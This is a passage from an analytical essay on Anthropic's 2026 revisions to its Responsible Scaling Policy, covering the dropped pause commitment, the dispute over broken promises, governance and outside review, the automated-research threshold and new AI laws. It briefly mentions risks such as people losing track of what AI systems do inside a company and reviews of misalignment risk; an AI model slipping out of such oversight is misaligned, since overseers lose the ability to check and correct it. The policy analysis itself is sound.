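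Mowshowitz replied that endorsing this logic publicly makes other companies less willing to accept sacrifices for safety. The premise also supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and version 2 already had an exception for that situation.

**A pause would not prompt governments to act.** Because of the grey zone, Anthropic would probably have to pause long before it could prove that its models were dangerous. Karnofsky thought such a pause would look like a false alarm and would help competitors raise money and recruit staff. He added that a company calling for a slowdown is more credible when it is one of the leading AI developers.

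Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action. They doubted that a Risk Report would get the same reaction if it called the risk unacceptable and then justified deployment anyway. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that Anthropic treated political will as something outside its control, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly dismissed the idea of a pause. Karnofsky's premise was a judgment about the politics of early 2026. He accepted that a lone pause might be right in other circumstances, but did not think anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

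**Severe penalties distort risk assessment.** Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected it to be more honest once an unwelcome finding no longer carried that penalty.

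This is the strongest of the five premises, because Karnofsky saw the effect from inside Anthropic. It also confirms what Habryka had said in 2023 about tests that a company must pass to proceed. But removing the penalty does not remove the commercial reasons to understate a risk. A company that relies on arguments about marginal risk also has a reason to understate how much risk its own models add. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

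The penalty may also have motivated useful work. Karnofsky thinks realistic goals motivate people more, just as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. Mowshowitz doubted that missing an aspirational goal would look bad enough to provide the same incentive.

**The strictest security targets were out of reach.** In February 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have a similar effect. In its announcement, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the level above SL4, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry mostly call for SL4, so the claim that SL4 was also unattainable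 rests on Karnofsky's estimate.

Even if he is right, the premise is not an argument against the original promise, because a pause commitment exists for the case in which a company cannot build the safeguards in time. Anthropic had concluded that this was likely to happen and that it did not want to pause when it did. Habryka also said he had repeatedly told Anthropic staff that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and that they had dismissed this. If he was right, Anthropic could have known about the problem when it made the promise.

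### The three options

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after comparing the company's three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use its exception when the time came, which would give it a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep.

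The comparison assumes that Anthropic would not have accepted the consequences of a pause. It also leaves out a variant Karnofsky considered, in which Anthropic would have prepared the new policy but kept the old one in force until it needed the exception. He did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he rejected it, partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans and partly because he expected nobody to react when Anthropic invoked the exception. In his view, competitors would then have learned that a company can discard its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

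Anthropic could also have dropped the pause without making its other promises so soft. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or required board approval for any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did.

### The charge of a broken promise

Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. But he thought people should still hold the company to account for what it had led them to believe.

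As evidence, he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", and that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He also cited a public exchange in which a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

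After the change, Hubinger argued in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had only said the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. He added that the case for RSPs had always depended on turning them into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. His defence is literally correct, but a reader told where a company will stop will reasonably assume it intends to stop there.

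Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, conceded more. He said that much of the policy's first version and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety, though he thought the earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more.

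Karnofsky wrote that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed to a unilateral pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He took significant personal responsibility for the decision to change the policy, but not for that impression. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

The timing supports the critics. According to Thomas, many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic revised its policy that March and again in May, kept the implied pause both times, and did not tell the public it was dropping the pause until February 2026. The old policy had not yet required a pause, so Anthropic did not violate its text. But the company did go back on the promise as its own staff had described it, and for about a year outsiders relied on a commitment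 that people inside the company were working to remove.

The dispute resumed in the autumn, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included version 3.0 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei answered him on X on 21 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei conceded the company could have handled three of the nine matters better, but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

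Amodei's broader defence was that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety. One of his nine examples, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), was Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had these models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought it had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The example shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay that no capability threshold requires. But Anthropic only held back a release in this case, whereas under the old policy it had also promised to stop training.

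On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, a coalition including the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company". The charge of weakening fits version 3.0, but Anthropic announced that change and Karnofsky defended it at length, so "quietly" better describes the year before the announcement.

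### Delays and commitments since the change

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic delayed a model, though no published rule clearly required it to. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that the company had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

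The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without a prior commitment. It is weaker evidence about the kind of pause the old policy implied, which could have lasted years. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may not qualify, and investors did not seem to expect much harm. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

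Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which he announced the delay, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". That is a promise to stop alone if necessary, although Anthropic had justified version 3.0 by arguing that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

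Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the wait hopelessly short. In an earlier essay, he had compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. Still, outsiders can judge a fixed number of days more easily than most of the promises in version 3.0.

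There is little evidence that other companies followed Anthropic in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund feared in March that some would use version 3.0 as an excuse to do so without adding anything in return, but they gave no example. OpenAI added its exception ten months before Anthropic's change, so it could not have been responding to it. The clearest move in the other direction is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 agreement on AI safety. Amodei reports that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Such evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide a danger, but their presence does not commit it to stop.

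## Who decides, who checks and what happens after a breach

Outside evaluators add a check to a process that the company otherwise controls. The company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can amend the policy. Critics object that a company with billions of dollars at stake will tend to settle doubtful cases in its own favour. They also point out that nobody outside the company can make it comply if it breaks a voluntary promise.

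### Who can stop a decision at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic leaves the final decision on each Risk Report to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

| Who | Role under version 3.4 | Power to stop a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and approve the plans that follow from it | Yes |
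| Board | Learns of the decision afterwards; approves changes to the policy | Only if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives briefings; can demand an external review; approves the choice of reviewers; gives advice on policy changes | Same as the board |
| Staff | At least 200 read the full Risk Report; anyone can report a breach anonymously | None |
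| External reviewers | Read a private version of the report and publish their criticisms | None |
| Annual compliance reviewer | Checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | None |

The board and the Trust share a veto, which is the policy's only formal check on management's decision to proceed. Someone at the company must first conclude that marginal risk matters enough to trigger it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the officer in November 2026 was Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders and so also an insider. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

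If an employee reports a breach, Anthropic promises to investigate, correct any breach it confirms and protect the employee from retaliation. It will tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public, but the policy sets no penalty for breaches.

External reviewers can embarrass the company, and this has had some effect. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of its models automating research to be very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because its models had become too capable for most of its tests. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after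 the report, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public version. METR published its review in May, more than two months after the report, and Anthropic had not delayed any decision for it.

The terms of review also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication when METR staff reviewed a different part of the August Risk Report. Anthropic removed nothing. Its policy promises reviewers more freedom than that, but guarantees it only for the reviews the policy requires, which are those the Trust requests and those of heavily redacted reports on models that have crossed the threshold for automated research.

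### Lapses and outside grades

Anthropic first disclosed breaches of its policy in October 2024, when it published version 2.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. It had also replaced some tests named in the policy without first amending the policy, though its wording arguably required an amendment. The company judged that none of this had created much risk.

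These were small matters compared with the gap in its classifiers that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. But in both cases the company found the problem, assessed the harm itself and told the public. Disclosure is better than silence, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. Still, outsiders hear only about the breaches that a company notices and decides to publish.

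Several outside groups grade the frameworks. The strictest is SaferAI, the organisation Campos leads, which applies the standards of established risk management. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best feature of every framework would have scored 52 percent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers safety practices more broadly. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, the highest grade it awarded, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival.

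A company can dispute SaferAI's marks by arguing that standards from nuclear power or aviation don't suit AI. The 52 percent figure is harder to dismiss because it counts only measures that some AI company has already adopted on paper. But the graders mostly judge published documents, and they could not have learned from a good document that the classifiers were switched off.

### The threshold for automated research

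The objection to self-regulation is strongest at the threshold for automated AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, new dangers could arrive faster than a company can test for them or build safeguards. That speed is also commercially valuable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents this feedback loop in its prospectus as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals without it.

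Anthropic has repeatedly changed how it defines its threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model crossed the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so doubling the pace meant growth of about 1,000-fold (35 × 35) in a year.

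When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it admitted that the lower threshold was becoming hard to rule out because the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold later that month. Anthropic revised the remaining definition in April and July.

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to produce still more acceleration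 if it continues.

Anthropic illustrates a doubled pace with round numbers. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Gains multiply, so two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace has doubled when a company achieves an 81-fold gain, rather than an 18-fold one, in a single year.

The example implies a very large contribution from AI. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing independently, assumes that algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their labour, and its supply grows only at the usual rate,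 labour must increase by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, since the easiest discoveries are made first. "Twice as fast" for the company could therefore mean that each researcher does ten days' work in one day.

Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI does a great deal of the research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture progress that feeds on itself. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves out a situation in which people could still lose track of what AI systems are doing inside the company. The revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the date at which the next Risk Report would assess the company's models. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

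### "Less than a factor of 2"

In that Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because models had become too capable for its best tests.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

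METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

The same day, METR published a broader study of the pace of research at Anthropic. Between August and October, Anthropic had given it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They subjectively estimated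 that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the increase, and they ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, which shows progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about task difficulty, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger. Cotra read the public material and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but someone relying on the benchmarks alone could reasonably disagree.

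McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. That is a serious argument, since publishing such methods could accelerate the progress the threshold is about. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust a reviewer Anthropic selected, while Anthropic can withhold the evidence behind the review. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

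### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the threshold and announced the result in a prospectus for investors. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

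One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The company wrote in the card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. These statements about one existing model are compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's pace and its future models. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on an acceleration it only expects.

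Acting on expectations makes sense here, because a benchmark records research that has already taken place and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. Measurement is not getting easier either, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had METR leave out forecasts for future models, among other evidence.

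The policy then required little beyond the research, record-keeping and testing that Anthropic had planned for this threshold. It had already completed one of these plans, on finding jailbreaks. It also had to publish progress reports that at least one independent expert would review. Anthropic had to delay development in only two situations. The first was if it had clear evidence that it led all its competitors. The second was if it had strong evidence that every competitor that had such a model, or was about to have one, could make a strong case that the risk was contained, and Anthropic had not yet matched their protections.

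Some of the remaining duties are also hard to apply. Both promises to delay and the strictest rules on external review depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing the threshold. But a company can meet the threshold through its expected pace without saying that any existing model has crossed it. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

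Anthropic has since announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was a precaution and did not follow a security incident. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat underestimates this. The figures are speculative, but they suggest that the 14-day wait, though less dramatic, matters more if Anthropic keeps to it.

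Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. It said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that these evaluators would have access comparable to its own risk teams', verify its safety practices and report incidents. In the same paper, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

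The episode does not support the crudest form of the objection to self-regulation. Anthropic declared the threshold met while its newest model still fell short of it, and before the public evidence required it to. But by November the declaration had few consequences for the company, because the policy no longer imposed a general duty to pause. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would be more candid without that duty. The declaration also appeared in a securities filing, so the legal liability companies can face for misleading investors could explain it too.

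### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a voluntary framework into a legal duty. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements cover those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

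This only partly answers the complaint that nobody can enforce the promises, because the company still decides what to promise. The law may encourage softer wording, since a firm commitment creates much more legal exposure than a vague aspiration. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

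Whether a company has breached its framework can depend on the framework's wording, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

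New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

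The European Union goes further. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may continue developing or selling a model only if the risk stays within that level. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. These powers come closest to a compulsory pause, but they cover sales in Europe, and none of the three laws explicitly lets an authority halt a training run.

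The White House accord of September 2026 adds commitments that carry no penalties. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would go beyond all of these. It would let the government block a dangerous model's training, its use inside the company or its release. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models rather than trusting companies to weigh their own risks and benefits, but expects officials to face the same contested judgments about risk. Lifland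 would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.
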